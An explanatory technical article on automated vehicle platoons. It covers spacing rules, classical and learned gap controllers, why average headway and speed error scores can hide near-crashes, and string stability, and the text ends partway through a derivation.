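# Stability and headway safety of AI-controlled vehicle platoons: what is measured and where learned controllers fail

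## How a platoon keeps its gaps

A vehicle platoon is a string of cars or trucks that follow one another in one lane under automatic control, with no mechanical coupling. They drive closer together than most people would by hand and usually share data by radio. The front vehicle is the leader, those behind it are followers, and the last is the tail. Each follower measures the gap ahead many times a second and accelerates or brakes to keep it near a target. Engineers have long used a short formula with a few parameters to control the gap. Researchers now also train neural networks or prompt large language models to do this, and they mostly evaluate the result by how far gaps and speeds deviate from their targets on average. A platoon can score well on this measure and still come close to a crash, because one bad second barely changes an average.

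### Why short gaps are worth having

Shorter gaps let a lane carry more vehicles. If all vehicles travel at speed v, the lane carries v / (L + h·v) vehicles per second, where h is the time gap between vehicles and L is one vehicle length plus the gap at standstill. A model calculation in *Modelling supported driving as an optimal control cycle* (2014) gives a capacity of 3,050 vehicles per hour for a time gap of 1.0 s and 2,142 for 1.5 s, a drop of about 30%. The formula reproduces both figures with v = 120 km/h and L = 6 m.

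Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which many cars on sale already have, uses only the car's own sensors. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds data that other vehicles send by radio. *A Spring-Mass-Damper-Based Platooning Logic for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a simulation that used the time gaps drivers had chosen in a field test. ACC barely changed the capacity of a single-lane freeway, while CACC raised it noticeably once a moderate to high share of cars had it, because drivers trusted the quicker system enough to choose a shorter gap. *California study finds cooperative adaptive cruise control reduced headways* (2018), from the U.S. Department of Transportation, reports that in simulations of urban intersections, CACC cut time headway from 2.05 s to 0.80 s and raised flow from 1,400 to 3,000 vehicles an hour.

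Trucks also drive close together to reduce air drag. In a three-truck test summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the platoon burned 5.2 to 7.8% less fuel at gaps of 17 to 43 m. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) ran two trucks 6 to 23 m apart and measured fuel savings of up to 5.3% for the lead truck and 9.7% for the one behind. According to NREL, the usual safe gap for a tractor-trailer at 105 km/h is six to seven seconds. Its platooned trucks drove 0.2 to 0.8 seconds apart, so the controller has to make up for nearly all the time a driver would normally have to respond.

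### Distance, time and the two spacing rules

Headway here means the distance in metres from a follower's front bumper to the rear of the vehicle ahead. Time headway is that distance divided by the follower's speed. A car 20 m behind another at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has a time headway of 20 / 15 = 1.33 s, which is the time it needs to reach the other car's current rear bumper position. At 30 m/s, the same 20 m gives a time headway of only 0.67 s, so distance alone is a poor guide to danger.

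A controller needs a target, and the common choices fit one formula. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, write the desired headway as

d = r + h·v

where r is the distance to keep at standstill, h the desired time gap and v the follower's own speed. With h above zero this is the constant-time-gap rule, and the target grows with speed. With h = 0 it is the constant-distance rule, and the target stays at r metres whatever the speed. The table compares a fixed 20 m with a rule of 2 m plus 1.2 s, numbers chosen so that both ask for the same headway at 15 m/s.

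| Speed | Fixed distance: headway | Fixed distance: time headway | 2 m + 1.2 s: headway | 2 m + 1.2 s: time headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 20 m | 4.00 s | 8 m | 1.60 s |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | 1.33 s | 20 m | 1.33 s |
| 30 m/s | 20 m | 0.67 s | 38 m | 1.27 s |

Drivers on ordinary roads normally keep a time gap of roughly 1 to 3 s, according to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019), and the ISO standard for ACC also recommends a constant time gap. Truck platoons have relied on a constant distance instead, while CACC has relied on a constant time gap, according to Caltrans, California's transport department. Some engineers reserve the word "platoon" for strings of vehicles that keep a constant distance, but machine-learning researchers use it for both kinds.

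That literature also mostly scores its controllers against a fixed distance. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020) built two simulated tests that later researchers have reused. In Catch-up, one vehicle starts with a large gap to close, and in Slow-down, the target speed falls. Both tests have a target headway of 20 m and a final target speed of 15 m/s. But Slow-down starts at 22.5 m/s or faster, where 20 m is a time headway of at most 0.89 s, compared with 1.33 s at the final target speed. A vehicle exactly 20 m behind the one ahead gets a perfect headway score at both speeds, but it has less time to react at the start.

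### One control cycle

A following vehicle repeats the same few operations while driving. First, its radar, camera or lidar measures the headway and the relative speed, which is how fast the gap is opening or closing.

Cars in a CACC system also receive radio messages. In Massow and colleagues' design, each car receives them only from the car directly ahead, which transmits its speed, its measured acceleration and the acceleration its controller has just commanded. In Chu and colleagues' tests, every vehicle shares its headway, speed and acceleration with neighbours up to two places away, and in some platoons the leader broadcasts to everyone. More senders give each car more information about what is coming, but they also make the channel busier and increase packet loss, which is why Massow and colleagues used only one sender per car.

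The controller then calculates the spacing error e, which is the actual headway minus the desired one and is negative when the vehicle is too close. It uses e, the relative speed and any radio data to compute a commanded acceleration u, which it limits to what the vehicle can do or what the designers allow (2.5 m/s² in either direction in Chu and colleagues' tests).

Last, the drivetrain responds, and it responds late. A standard model has two parts: a pure delay φ in which nothing happens, and then a gradual approach to the command with time constant τ,

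rate of change of acceleration = (u(t − φ) − a) / τ.

Massow and colleagues simulated a response delay of φ = 0.2 s followed by a lag with time constant τ = 0.1 s. If the controller commands 2 m/s², the car does not respond for 0.2 s, then reaches about 63% of the commanded acceleration at 0.3 s and about 95% at 0.5 s. At 15 m/s, it travels about 7.5 m in that 0.5 s.

How often the cycle repeats also matters. Massow and colleagues simulated a new command every 0.05 s, and Chu and colleagues every 0.1 s. *MACRO-LLM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which language models drive the platoon, used steps of 0.5 s. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 0.75 m, 1.5 m and 7.5 m respectively between decisions.

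Radio lets a following car respond sooner and so keep more of its gap. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² for three seconds, losing 9 m/s, and the follower copies that braking perfectly but D seconds late. The follower ends up 9·D metres closer. An ACC car can respond only once its sensors show the car ahead slowing, and its own drivetrain then takes the 0.3 s described above, so it loses 2.7 m of gap even with flawless sensing and a flawless controller. A CACC car receives the braking command when the car ahead issues it, before that car's brakes have acted. If the two drivetrains are alike, their lags cancel and only the radio delay remains. A radio delay of 0.05 s reduces the gap by 0.45 m. The drivetrains in a real platoon differ, and much of the engineering in Massow and colleagues' work deals with the difference between petrol and hybrid cars.

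By the same calculation, a constant time gap is easier to maintain than a constant distance. When the speed falls by 9 m/s, a target gap of r + 0.3·v shrinks by 2.7 m, which is exactly the distance the follower loses by reacting late, so it has no error to correct. Under a constant-distance rule, the follower has to recover the 2.7 m, and it can do so only by braking harder than the car ahead did. If each follower does this in turn, the braking gets harder from car to car.

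Experimenters have still achieved short time gaps. According to Massow and colleagues, fairly simple controllers have held 0.7 s in real cars, and controllers that compensate for delay have reached 0.25 s with identical cars and 0.3 s with mixed ones. Their own cars held a constant distance of under 3 m while pulling away from standstill, as at a traffic light. The researchers accepted that disturbances would grow along the string and limited its length.

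### The classical controllers

Papers on learned controllers need something to compare against, and a few formulas come up again and again.

Proportional-derivative (PD) control adds a term for the spacing error to a term for how fast that error is changing. In its simplest form the second term is just the relative speed:

u = k₁·e + k₂·(v_ahead − v)

The gain k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects errors in its gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. The review *Car-Following Models* (2023) presents a law with these two gains as a classical constant-time-gap model. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds a third term that accumulates past error, which removes small lasting offsets.

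Standard CACC adds the acceleration of the car ahead, which arrives by radio. Formulas vary, but the one in *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) shows the logic. Without the pure delay φ it reads

u = a + (τ/h)·(a_ahead − a + k_p·e + k_d·ė)

where a is the follower's own acceleration and ė is the rate at which the spacing error changes. Put this command into the drivetrain model above and every other quantity drops out, leaving ë + k_d·ė + k_p·e = 0 (ë is the rate of change of ė). That is the equation of a damped spring, so the spacing error dies away by itself whatever the car ahead does. The cancellation needs an exact a_ahead and an exact τ, and a real car has neither.

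The intelligent driver model (IDM) began as a description of human traffic. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce jams on German freeways. It gives the acceleration as

acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here a is the vehicle's maximum acceleration (not its current one), v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, s the actual headway, s₀ the standstill distance, T the time gap, b a comfortable braking rate and Δv the closing speed. The first two terms in the bracket raise the vehicle's speed towards v₀. The last term brakes it, and grows steeply once s falls below the desired headway s\*.

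*Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Jiang, Choi and Sun, 2024) uses an IDM with a = 3 m/s², b = 2 m/s², v₀ = 120 km/h, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s and δ = 4. With these values, a car following steadily at 15 m/s settles at a gap of about 25 m. If the car ahead suddenly drops to 12 m/s, s\* jumps from 24.5 m to about 33.7 m and the formula commands braking at about 2.6 m/s². This untuned IDM would never settle at the 20 m target in Chu and colleagues' tests, even though it drives well. Meeting the target would require lowering T to about 1.17 s. Chen and colleagues tuned the classical parameters to the task before comparing their language-model agents with PD, PID, IDM and CACC, which is the fair way to compare them.

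Treiber and colleagues describe IDM as accident-free. A car approaching a standing obstacle at speed v and distance s needs constant braking of at least v²/(2s) to avoid a collision. If that rate exceeds the comfortable rate b, IDM brakes harder than necessary, which brings the situation back under control. But IDM sets the acceleration directly, with no drivetrain lag, so the accident-free property does not necessarily hold for a car that responds 0.3 s late.

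### Where a learned part enters the loop

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023) define the usual terms in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is now usually a neural network. For a platoon, the observation might be speed, acceleration, headway and relative speed. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the reward falls with the square of the headway error and of the speed error, with a small penalty for harsh acceleration and a penalty of 1,000 for a collision, which they define as a headway under 1 m. The network starts without a car-following rule and tries actions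 in simulation, for a million steps in this case, while the training algorithm makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function from measurements to an action, much like IDM.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains a policy for several vehicles at once, usually towards a shared reward. This suits a platoon, where one car's braking affects the car behind it. Training the vehicles together also makes learning harder, because the other vehicles are part of each vehicle's environment and their behaviour keeps changing while it learns.

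A language-model agent needs no driving practice. Software writes the vehicle's situation and goal into a text prompt, a general-purpose large language model outputs an action, and the software extracts its numerical value. Chen and colleagues require the output to follow a fixed format and query the model again, up to three times, if it does not.

"Controlled by AI" can mean different things, depending on what the learned part is allowed to output. In the most restricted version, a network only tunes a classical controller. Chu and colleagues' vehicles run an optimal velocity model, an older car-following formula that moves the car towards a preferred speed for each headway, from zero at 5 m to full speed at 35 m. The network picks one of four settings for the formula's two gains, one on headway and one on relative speed, and the formula sets the acceleration. This rules out many bad actions,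 but one of the four settings has both gains at zero, so the car does not react to the vehicle ahead.

Jiang and colleagues instead let the network correct a classical controller, IDM. The vehicle applies the sum of IDM's acceleration and the network's adjustment. They chose this design after finding that training often became unstable when the network set the acceleration directly. They also object to the hand-written safety limits that direct control tends to need, because a network learns little about situations in which a limit keeps overriding it. They argue that IDM guarantees a minimum level of performance, but this holds only while the adjustment stays small. If IDM commands braking at 3 m/s² and the network adds 3 m/s² of acceleration, the car does not brake.

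In the remaining option, the learned part sets the acceleration itself, as in most earlier reinforcement-learning work on CACC and in Chen and colleagues' system. Each of their agents proposes an acceleration for its own vehicle and recommends others for its neighbours, and the agents exchange proposals for up to three rounds before every step. A language model is far too slow to do this in real time, so Chen and colleagues also tested having the model give instructions only every third, fifth or tenth step. At every tenth step, the instructions come 5 s apart, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 75 m. In the design they propose for such use, a conventional controller such as PID runs underneath and overrides the plan whenever a safety threshold is crossed, so this controller keeps the vehicles apart in an emergency between two calls to the model.

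## Headway and velocity errors, and what averages hide

Researchers who test learned controllers usually summarize each run with four numbers, two for headway and two for speed. Chen and colleagues use all four and give the formulas.

### The four scores

Take N vehicles and T time steps. Let hᵢ(t) be the headway of vehicle i at step t in metres (not the time gap h of the spacing rules) and H the target headway. The root mean square error of headway is

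RMSE-H = √( Σₜ Σᵢ (hᵢ(t) − H)² / (N·T) )

In words: subtract the target from every headway at every step, square the differences, average them over all vehicles and steps at once, and take the square root. The result is in metres, and it rewards staying near the target. RMSE-V does the same for speed, with the leader's speed as the target:

RMSE-V = √( Σₜ Σᵢ (vᵢ(t) − v_leader)² / (N·T) )

SD-H and SD-V contain no target. At each step, take the standard deviation of headway (or speed) across the platoon, then average those values over the run:

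SD-H = (1/T) · Σₜ √( Σᵢ (hᵢ(t) − h̄(t))² / N )

Here h̄(t) is the platoon's average headway at that step. Chen and colleagues interpret a low SD as high coordination stability. However, SD measures how closely the vehicles' headways match, so it can be low even when they are all wrong. If every vehicle follows at 2 m for the whole run, SD-H is zero.

In each row below, eight vehicles hold constant headways for a whole run with a 20 m target. RMSE-H is the same every time.

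| Headways | RMSE-H | SD-H | Smallest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at 25 m | 5.0 m | 0 m | 25 m |
| All eight at 15 m | 5.0 m | 0 m | 15 m |
| Four at 25 m, four at 15 m | 5.0 m | 5.0 m | 15 m |
| Seven at 20 m, one at 5.9 m | 5.0 m | 4.7 m | 5.9 m |

At any step, the mean squared headway error equals the square of the platoon's average offset from the target headway plus the square of the standard deviation across vehicles. The same relation holds for velocity, so for the same vehicles and run, SD-H can never exceed RMSE-H and SD-V can never exceed RMSE-V.

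Two entries in Chen and colleagues' Catch-up results break this rule. LAMEN, a method in which language models negotiate with one another, has an RMSE-H of 1.891 m and an SD-H of 3.320 m. DMPO, a trained multi-agent controller, has an RMSE-V of 0.534 m/s and an SD-V of 1.349 m/s. Either these entries are wrong or the code departs from the printed formulas, perhaps by counting different vehicles. This matters for the headline comparison, in which Chen and colleagues report an SD-H 87.7% below LAMEN's.

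### A near-crash with a good score

Suppose eight vehicles run for 60 s with a target headway of 20 m. One of them follows the car ahead at 1 m for 2 s, and there are no other errors.

The error is 19 m, and its square is 361. It lasts for 2 vehicle-seconds out of 8 × 60 = 480, so

RMSE-H = √(361 × 2 / 480) = √1.504 ≈ 1.23 m

For SD-H, the average headway during those 2 s is (7 × 20 + 1) / 8 = 17.625 m. Seven vehicles are 2.375 m above the average and one is 16.625 m below it, which makes the standard deviation 6.28 m. For the other 58 s it is zero, so

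SD-H = 6.28 × 2 / 60 ≈ 0.21 m

Chen and colleagues' best published Catch-up scores for eight vehicles, from their own system, are 1.237 m and 0.409 m. The near-crash scores better on both, and it would not count as a collision in Chu and colleagues' tests, where a collision means a headway under 1 m.

This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because no car can jump from 20 m to 1 m and back. The comparison also favors the example, because a Catch-up run starts with a large gap to close, while the example starts with no error.

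A car could drive a gentler version, in which the tail vehicle accelerates at 2.5 m/s², the limit in Chu and colleagues' tests, and then brakes at the same rate, so that it matches the speed of the car ahead just as the gap reaches 1 m. It keeps braking to open the gap and then accelerates back to 15 m/s at 20 m. The episode takes 11 s. Ignoring drivetrain lag, the scores for a 60 s run are 1.78 m for RMSE-H, 0.60 m/s for RMSE-V, 0.58 m for SD-H and 0.21 m/s for SD-V. The PD controller that Chen and colleagues tuned for Catch-up scored 1.894, 1.149, 1.084 and 0.562, which is worse on all four. Even allowing for the easier start, a tail vehicle that nearly hits the car ahead once a minute would have respectable scores.

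RMSE-H also depends on the length of the run. The same 2 s at 1 m gives an RMSE-H of 0.87 m over a 120 s run, but 3.0 m if the researcher scores only a 10 s window around the event. Including more vehicles with small errors also lowers RMSE-H, which is one reason it can fall as a platoon grows.

### Too close counts the same as too far

Squaring removes the sign of an error, so with a 20 m target, headways of 15 m and 25 m each add 25 m² to the sum. At 15 m/s, these are time headways of 1.0 s, which is dangerous, and 1.67 s, which only wastes some road.

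*TRACER* (2026) includes a simulated case in which the run with the lower spacing error came closer to the car ahead. The paper compares ways of restoring a car's trajectory after an attacker interferes with its adaptive cruise control. Six cars drive on a 300 m ring road, and an attack on one of them lasts 30 s. Without an attack, that car's smallest spacing over the same period is about 33.4 m. One of the restoration methods is a transformer, a type of neural network that here predicts the trajectory from past observations. When the attack froze the car's speed reading, the transformer's spacing RMSE was 10.06 m and the smallest spacing was 43.1 m. When the attack made the car follow a more distant one by hiding the cars in between, the RMSE was 8.37 m and the smallest spacing was 19.1 m, 24 m less than in the first attack.

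RMSE can also hide how close the cars get within a single platoon. Abdelrahman, Shehata and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Decentralized Cooperative Platoon using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated eight cars with a target gap of 10 m. In one test the leader slowed suddenly, held the lower speed for almost 10 s and then sped up again. The first gap had an RMSE of 1.89 m, and its largest error was 3.2 m too long. The fourth gap had a lower RMSE, 1.73 m, but its largest error was 4.7 m too short, which left 5.3 m between the cars. The third gap had an RMSE of 2.16 m and shrank to 4 m. RMSE does not show whether a gap was too long or too short, but the paper also lists the largest signed error for each gap.

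Chu and colleagues' training penalty partly distinguishes headways that are too short from those that are too long. It adds 5·(10 − h)² to the symmetric squared cost whenever the headway h falls below 10 m. At 5 m, this adds 125 to a squared headway error of 225. At 15 m it adds nothing, so a gap 5 m too short is still penalized as much as one 5 m too long. After training, they report the average headway, which keeps the sign of the error but lets opposite errors cancel. For example, four vehicles at 15 m and four at 25 m average to the 20 m target.

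### One name, several calculations

A reader has to check what each paper calculated before comparing their scores, because even headway has more than one definition. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) defines it as the difference between two vehicles' positions, which includes a vehicle length if both positions refer to the same point on the car. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) defines it as the bumper-to-bumper gap plus the vehicle length. With 5 m cars, a headway of 20 m by this definition leaves 15 m between the bumpers. Jiang and colleagues use headway to mean a time in seconds.

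The reference speed also varies. Chen and colleagues' formula for RMSE-V uses the leader's speed, but their task description sets a target of 15 m/s. The formula is hard to reconcile with their own system's Slow-down scores, an RMSE-H of 0.496 m and an RMSE-V of 3.310 m/s. A vehicle driving 3.3 m/s faster or slower than the leader gains or loses 3.3 m every second, so a platoon with speed errors that large could not keep its gaps within about half a metre of the target.

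A fixed reference of 15 m/s would explain the numbers. In the mildest case in Chu and colleagues' version of the test, the leader slows steadily from 22.5 to 15 m/s over the first 30 s of a 60 s run. If every follower matched the leader's speed exactly, RMSE-V would be zero against the leader's speed but 7.5/√6 ≈ 3.06 m/s against a fixed 15 m/s. If Chen and colleagues did use the fixed value, most of the speed error in their Slow-down results comes from the leader's planned slowing and is a poor measure of how well the others followed.

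Chen and colleagues pool the squared errors of all vehicles, whereas Abdelrahman and colleagues give a separate RMSE for each gap, calculated over time. In one of their tests the followers had to drive off without the leader, so the first gap grew, to an RMSE of 347 m. The other six gaps had RMSEs of 1.11 m or less. A pooled RMSE would have been about 131 m, which would not have shown that six of the seven gaps had small errors.

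A third option is to calculate an RMSE for each vehicle and average the results. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) does this for a string of five vehicles and reports an average distance RMSE of 0.07 in simulation and 0.95 in a test with one real car in the string. The average doesn't show which vehicles had the extra error. If it all came from the real car, that car's RMSE would be about 4.5.

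Standard deviation can mean the spread across vehicles at one moment, as in SD-H, or the variation of one quantity over time. *TRACER* uses the second kind for speed and divides one car's standard deviation by that of the car ahead. Chu and colleagues do not define theirs, but it presumably describes variation over time. In their Catch-up test, the ConseNet controller has a headway standard deviation of 0, yet one vehicle starts 60 to 80 m behind the car ahead and the other seven start at 20 m, so the spread across vehicles cannot be zero throughout. ConseNet also earned the worst reward of the six controllers in that test, so its zero standard deviation did not indicate good control.

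The 2 s near-crash shows how much these choices matter. All the figures below describe the same run.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| RMSE pooled over eight vehicles and 60 s | 1.23 m |
| RMSE for each vehicle, averaged over the eight | 0.43 m |
| RMSE of the one vehicle that came too close | 3.47 m |
| RMSE pooled over eight vehicles, 10 s window only | 3.00 m |
| Spread across vehicles, averaged over time (SD-H) | 0.21 m |
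| Standard deviation over time for each vehicle, averaged over the eight | 0.43 m |
| Standard deviation over time of the vehicle that came too close | 3.41 m |

The averages also depend on which runs are included. Chu and colleagues average only over runs without a crash, so a controller's published averages can improve if it crashes in the runs it handles worst.

### Measures that look for danger

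Traffic-safety researchers use separate measures for how close a situation came to an accident. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) distinguishes measures for one moment from measures for a whole run. Taking the minimum, maximum, mean or some other summary of a single-moment measure gives a measure for the whole run. According to the review, nobody can yet say which summary is best in general. For rare, brief events, the mean is a poor choice, as the near-crash shows.

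**Minimum gap** is the smallest headway that any vehicle reaches in a run. For the near-crash it is 1 m, regardless of how long the run lasts or how many other vehicles keep a safe gap. It does not account for speed, which determines how much time a gap leaves, or for duration. A vehicle that spends a tenth of a second at 5 m has the same minimum gap as one that spends a minute there.

**Time to collision** is the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their present speeds:

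TTC = gap / (v − v_ahead)

Time to collision is defined only when the follower is faster than the vehicle ahead, and otherwise researchers treat it as infinite. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used measure of its kind. It can reveal danger that headway error misses. If the target gap is 20 m, a vehicle exactly 20 m behind another has no headway error even if it is closing at 10 m/s, but its time to collision is 2 s.

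Jiang and colleagues treat times to collision of 4 s and 1.5 s as critical values. In the drivable version of the near-crash, the time to collision falls to 0.89 s and stays under 1.5 s for about 2.4 s.

A time to collision of 1.5 s is more serious at a higher closing speed. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the follower must brake at (closing speed)² / (2 × gap) to avoid hitting it. At 1.5 s, a follower closing at 6 m/s has 9 m left and must brake at 2 m/s². A follower closing at 12 m/s has 18 m left and must brake at 4 m/s², which is more than Chu and colleagues' vehicles can do.

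Time to collision also fails at equal speeds. Two cars 1 m apart, both at 15 m/s, have an infinite time to collision, so the metric would miss the danger during the 2 s at 1 m in the first version of the near-crash. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* describes a variant that assumes the car ahead brakes while the follower keeps its speed. For cars at equal speeds, the time until impact is √(2 × gap / braking rate). If the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s², impact comes after 0.82 s from a gap of 1 m and after 3.65 s from 20 m. This variant suits platoons better, because their vehicles mostly travel at nearly equal speeds and the main worry is a sudden stop ahead.

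An infinite value also makes an ordinary average impossible. One solution is to invert the quantity, so that an infinite value, which means no danger, becomes zero. Another is to add up the time spent below a threshold. The review describes this total and a second version that weights each moment by how far the value is below the threshold. Both totals grow with the length of the run, so a fair comparison has to divide each total by that length.

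Jiang and colleagues found that MADDPG, a multi-agent reinforcement learning method, did better than IDM on the averages but worse on these threshold measures. They simulated ten followers behind cars recorded on a Californian freeway. MADDPG had better average speed, jerk and time headway (they treat shorter headway as more efficient), and it passed on less of the leader's acceleration. But its count of moments with a time to collision under 4 s was 298.6, against 201.6 for IDM, and its count under 1.5 s was 86.6, against 78.7.

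**Collision count** records the outcome everyone wants to avoid, and averages can't hide it if researchers publish it. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* includes a collision rate as a check on gains in speed and road capacity. But crashes are rare and researchers run few tests. A controller that crashed in 5.8% of runs would still get through 50 test runs without a crash one time in twenty. Chen and colleagues average over five runs, and a controller that crashed in 45% of runs would get through all five without a crash just as often. Abdelrahman and colleagues list no accidents in any test with the radio link on and one in the test with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review notes that safety arguments based on accidents alone rest on very small samples, and it recommends counting near misses as well.

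**Jerk** is the rate at which acceleration changes. In simulation it is the change in acceleration between two steps divided by the step length, so a change of 1 m/s² is a jerk of 10 m/s³ with steps of 0.1 s and 2 m/s³ with steps of 0.5 s. Measuring jerk reveals harsh control that the averages miss. If a vehicle switches between 2.5 m/s² of acceleration and 2.5 m/s² of braking every 0.1 s, its speed varies by 0.25 m/s and its gap by about 6 mm. Its RMSE and SD scores are close to perfect, but each switch is a jerk of 50 m/s³.

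*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) penalises jerk above 4 m/s³ as uncomfortable. The penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 50 for failing to join the platoon. Weighting safety far above comfort is sensible, because low jerk does not mean a vehicle is safe. For example, a follower that does not react when the car ahead brakes has zero jerk until the impact.

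| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE-H, RMSE-V | Large or lasting distance from the target | Brief near-crashes; whether a gap is too long or too short |
| SD-H, SD-V | Vehicles that differ from one another at the same moment | Errors that all vehicles share, even if every gap is 2 m |
| Minimum gap | The closest approach in the run | Speed, closing speed and duration |
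| Time to collision | Fast closing, even at the target gap | Tiny gaps at equal speeds; sudden braking ahead |
| Collision count | Crashes | Near misses; rare crashes when there are few runs |
| Jerk | Abrupt changes in acceleration | A smooth approach to a crash |

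## How a disturbance travels down the platoon

When the lead vehicle brakes gently for a few seconds, each follower has to respond to the vehicle ahead of it. A platoon is string stable if the disturbance does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. *A Review of Automatic Vehicle Following Systems* (Vegamoor, Darbha and Rajagopal, 2019) describes the usual test, in which the leader changes speed and the followers try to keep their desired distances. The spacing errors must stay within a limit that does not depend on the number of followers, and they must fade with time. Errors that grow along the platoon often end in a pile-up.

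### A stable car in an unstable string

Take the PD law with a time gap h. The standstill distance is a constant and does not affect how disturbances travel, so it can be left out:

a = k_p·(gap − h·v) + k_v·(v_ahead − v)

If the car ahead holds a steady speed, the follower's speed error y obeys

ÿ + (k_v + k_p·h)·ẏ + k_p·y = 0

This again behaves like a damped spring, so the error dies away for any positive gains. With k_p = 0.2 and k_v = 0.5, this holds even at h = 0 (the constant-distance rule), where the oscillation shrinks to about a twentieth of its size in 12 s. A test of one car behind a steady leader would correctly show that this controller is stable.

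In a platoon, though, the car ahead is usually speeding up or slowing down to correct an error of its own. The important measure is therefore the size of the follower's motion relative to that of the car ahead.

### Deriving the threshold

The gap changes at the rate v_ahead − v. Differentiating the follower law once with respect to time therefore removes the gap and leaves only speeds:

v̈ + (k_v + k_p·h)·v̇ + k_p·v = k_v·v̇_ahead + k_p·v_ahead

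The Laplace transform, a standard tool for linear equations, replaces each rate of change with a multiplication by s. The ratio of the follower's speed deviation to that of the car ahead is then

G(s) = (k_v·s + k_p) / (s² + (k_v + k_p·h)·s + k_p)

*L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (Monteil, Bouroche and Leith, 2016) derives the same ratio for car-following models in general and shows that it also describes how headway deviations pass from one vehicle to the next.

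Suppose the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular wave with frequency ω in radians per second, so that one cycle takes 2π/ω seconds. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the size of the follower's wave relative to the one ahead:

|G|² = (k_p² + k_v²·ω²) / ((k_p − ω²)² + (k_v + k_p·h)²·ω²)

The follower's wave is no larger than the one ahead when the numerator is no larger than the denominator. Multiplying out, cancelling the common terms and dividing by ω² leaves

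ω² + k_p·(k_p·h² + 2·k_v·h − 2) ≥ 0

The slowest waves are the hardest to satisfy, because ω² is then close to zero. The condition holds at every frequency only if

k_p·h² + 2·k_v·h ≥ 2

With k_p = 0.2 and k_v = 0.5, this becomes 0.2·h² + h ≥ 2, so the time gap h must be at least about 1.53 s. Keeping a constant distance means h = 0, which makes the left side zero, so it fails the condition whatever the gains. The table shows what happens below the threshold with the same gains.

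| Time gap h | Waves that grow | Largest amplification per follower | Size after seven followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant distance) | Longer than 9.9 s per cycle | 1.39 | 10.2 times the leader's |
| 0.5 s | Longer than 11.7 s | 1.19 | 3.4 times |
| 1.0 s | Longer than 15.7 s | 1.06 | 1.5 times |
| 1.53 s or more | None | 1.00 | No larger |

Slow oscillations in the leader's speed can grow as they travel down the platoon, while quick ones die out at every setting. At h = 1 s, the oscillation that grows most takes about 24 s per cycle.

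*String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (Besselink and Johansson, 2017) gives a more physical reason why the time gap matters. If every follower obeys its spacing rule perfectly, vehicles keeping a constant distance must all change speed at the same instant and by the same amount, so the last vehicle repeats the whole disturbance. Under a time gap, each vehicle's position is a smoothed copy of the position of the vehicle ahead, and the smoothing reduces the disturbance at every step. Real followers keeping a constant distance do worse than repeat the disturbance exactly, because they respond late.

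The same test works for other follower laws, as long as the acceleration depends smoothly on the follower's speed, the headway and the relative speed. Monteil and colleagues need only three numbers, which measure how strongly the acceleration responds to a small change in each variable. For IDM at 16.5 m/s, with the average parameters they had fitted to drivers on a Californian freeway, the test gives −0.063, and a negative value means that disturbances grow. The IDM that Jiang and colleagues used has a much higher maximum acceleration (3 m/s² instead of 0.77), and at 15 m/s it gives about +0.24, so it passes. Each result holds only for small disturbances around one speed, and Monteil and colleagues found that IDM becomes harder to stabilise at lower speeds.

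### What radio adds and delay takes back

Raising k_v to shorten the time gap fails in a real car, even though a gap of 0.5 s would satisfy the inequality at k_v = 2. The drivetrain lags behind its commands, and strong gains combined with this lag make the car overreact.

Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, show that if the lag has a time constant of up to τ₀, no choice of gains in this law gives string stability below a time gap of 2τ₀. String stability requires k_p·h² + 2·k_v·h to be at least 2. This sum is always smaller than 2h·(k_v + k_p·h), and the lag limits the gains to roughly 2τ₀·(k_v + k_p·h) ≤ 1, so the sum stays below h/τ₀ and can reach 2 only if h exceeds 2τ₀. For a truck with a lag of 0.5 s, the minimum gap is 1 s, or 30 m at 30 m/s, which Darbha and colleagues note is too far apart to save noticeable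 fuel. They also mention a platoon of three trucks that became string unstable at a time gap of about 0.35 s without radio.

In CACC the command also includes k_a·a_ahead, the acceleration of the vehicle ahead scaled by a gain. That leaves the gap and speed terms less to correct, and the threshold becomes

k_p·h² + 2·k_v·h ≥ 2·(1 − k_a)

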